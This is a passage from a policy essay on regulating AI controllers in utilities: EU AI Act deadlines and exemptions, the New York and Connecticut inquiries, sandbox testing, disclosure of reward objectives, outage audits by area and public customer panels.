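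None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment moved the date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling the same design. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who calls this "a loophole" and expects it to encourage companies to market risky systems early.

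The exemption is a particular problem for learned controllers because correcting an objective usually means retraining, and it is unclear whether authorities will treat retraining with a new weight as a significant design change. If they do, a utility that finds its controller unfair has a reason not to correct it, since the correction would trigger the Act's duties. If they don't, the utility could make the objective much worse and remain exempt.

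### American rules and the New York audit

The United States has no comparable federal law. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal regulator must approve them. Under these standards, operators are responsible for keeping the grid within its limits, whatever software they use. Local distribution is mostly a matter for the states, so a controller that chooses between two streets comes under a state regulator.

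The National Institute of Standards and Technology is also developing a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will be voluntary, but Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update For Energy* (2026) predicts that it will become the de facto standard for US energy companies.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 17 September. The commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies and procedures. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must then report twice a year, and that the commission will use the information to decide what further rules it needs.

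The commission's concerns include bias and "functional brittleness", which correspond closely to unequal burdens and failure under unfamiliar conditions. Utility Dive reports that the commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Its definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined objectives", so asking for those objectives would be a natural next step. A utility could list a pump scheduler in its inventory and describe the approval process in detail without disclosing how the reward weighs low water pressure against the cost of electricity.

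Most uses that companies have described so far are less direct than closed-loop control. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, mentions customer service, inspections and finding equipment faults. These can still affect who loses power. For example, if a model predicts faults less accurately in areas with few past inspections, repairs there may come later.

Connecticut may follow, as its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state regulator in October to investigate utilities' use of AI, citing statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting it (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the petition seeks details of each system, how much human oversight it has, and which outside vendors are involved. The vendor details matter because a utility that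 buys a finished controller may never have seen its reward function.

### Testing before use

RAND recommends that regulators create sandboxes, where companies can test AI before using it on the grid. It also wants regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, and the companies to be open about their plans. The EU already provides for regulatory sandboxes and, under certain conditions, real-world testing.

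A sandbox can catch dangerous behaviour before anyone loses power, which makes it the best of these measures against failure in unfamiliar conditions. But the result depends on what the regulator tests. If the pass mark is a low SAIDI on ordinary days, a controller that repeatedly cuts off the same 100 customers could pass. The tests should include storms that the vendor hasn't seen and record each customer group's outages separately. They should also run several companies' controllers together, since RAND's own simulations became unstable when many operators had AI.

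Utilities can reasonably object to the cost, which their customers would pay. A small municipal utility may have neither a detailed model of its network nor staff to run the tests. A regulator could reduce the burden by maintaining a shared simulator and requiring full tests only for controllers that can disconnect customers or overload equipment.

### Publishing the objective

An inventory shows where a utility uses AI. If the utility also published its controllers' objectives, outsiders could see, for example, that an hour of lost supply counts half as much in one district as in another, and could challenge that weighting before the next shortage.

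The main objection is security. An attacker who knows that a controller acts only when a line reaches 95% of its limit, and which lines are usually close to that level, can more easily plan an attack that the controller handles badly. Vendors may also regard their reward formulas as trade secrets.

These reasons justify keeping some details confidential, but not all. The values that rank customers, the longest outage a customer may face and the kinds of storm used in training reveal little about weak points in the network. A utility could publish these and give the regulator the thresholds, network data and full reward function in confidence. It would need a contract that obliges the vendor to hand over all this information. The amended AI Act is a step towards such contracts because it requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, according to Legal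 500.

Disclosure has a more basic limit, because two training runs with the same reward can produce policies that cut off different districts.

### Auditing results by area

An auditor examines what happened to customers, so the audit works even if the vendor keeps the reward secret. The utility would record each outage by feeder or neighbourhood, including outages on major-event days, and the auditor would compare outages across areas and customer groups. Smart meters already collect much of the necessary data.

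One year of records may not be enough, because even a controller that chooses between districts at random can cut off the same one several times in a row. The auditor should also run the controller through several hundred simulated shortages, which would show whether a pattern in the records was bad luck. Simulation can also show what the controller would do in a storm that hasn't happened, although only as accurately as the simulator allows.

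European data law makes some comparisons between groups harder. The amended AI Act lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and other data won't work. They may not pass the data to anyone else, so a utility relying on this rule would have to do the comparison itself and give the auditor only the results. Figures for whole neighbourhoods avoid this problem but can hide effects on small groups, such as people who use ventilators at home.

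Utilities may reply that they are already responsible for reliability, and that a regulator can penalise them for bad results without examining their software. This is sensible if the regulator measures the results that matter. But if it measures only SAIDI on ordinary days, a utility can score well while the same few households lose power repeatedly, and the penalties give it no reason to correct the controller. Audits by area would fix this without requiring the regulator to understand neural networks.

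### Letting the public choose

Some choices in a specification are not engineering questions. One example is how much extra cost is acceptable to give the worst-served street another three hours of power. A regulator could put such questions to a public hearing or a panel of customers, including people who depend on electrical equipment.

Panel members, like grid operators, would find it easier to judge trained controllers by their results than to choose weights. They could compare the average outage, the longest outage and the effect on bills, and the utility would use the controller they picked.

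A panel might still choose lower bills for most customers even if a few end up worse off. The regulator should therefore set minimum protections first, such as a maximum number of hours without power, and let the panel choose only among controllers that meet them.

Operators have a strong argument for keeping the engineering limits out of this process. They are legally responsible for the grid, and a public vote can't change how much current a line can carry. In an emergency, operators may also need to depart from the agreed priorities within minutes. The rules should allow this, provided the operator records the reason and the regulator reviews it afterwards.
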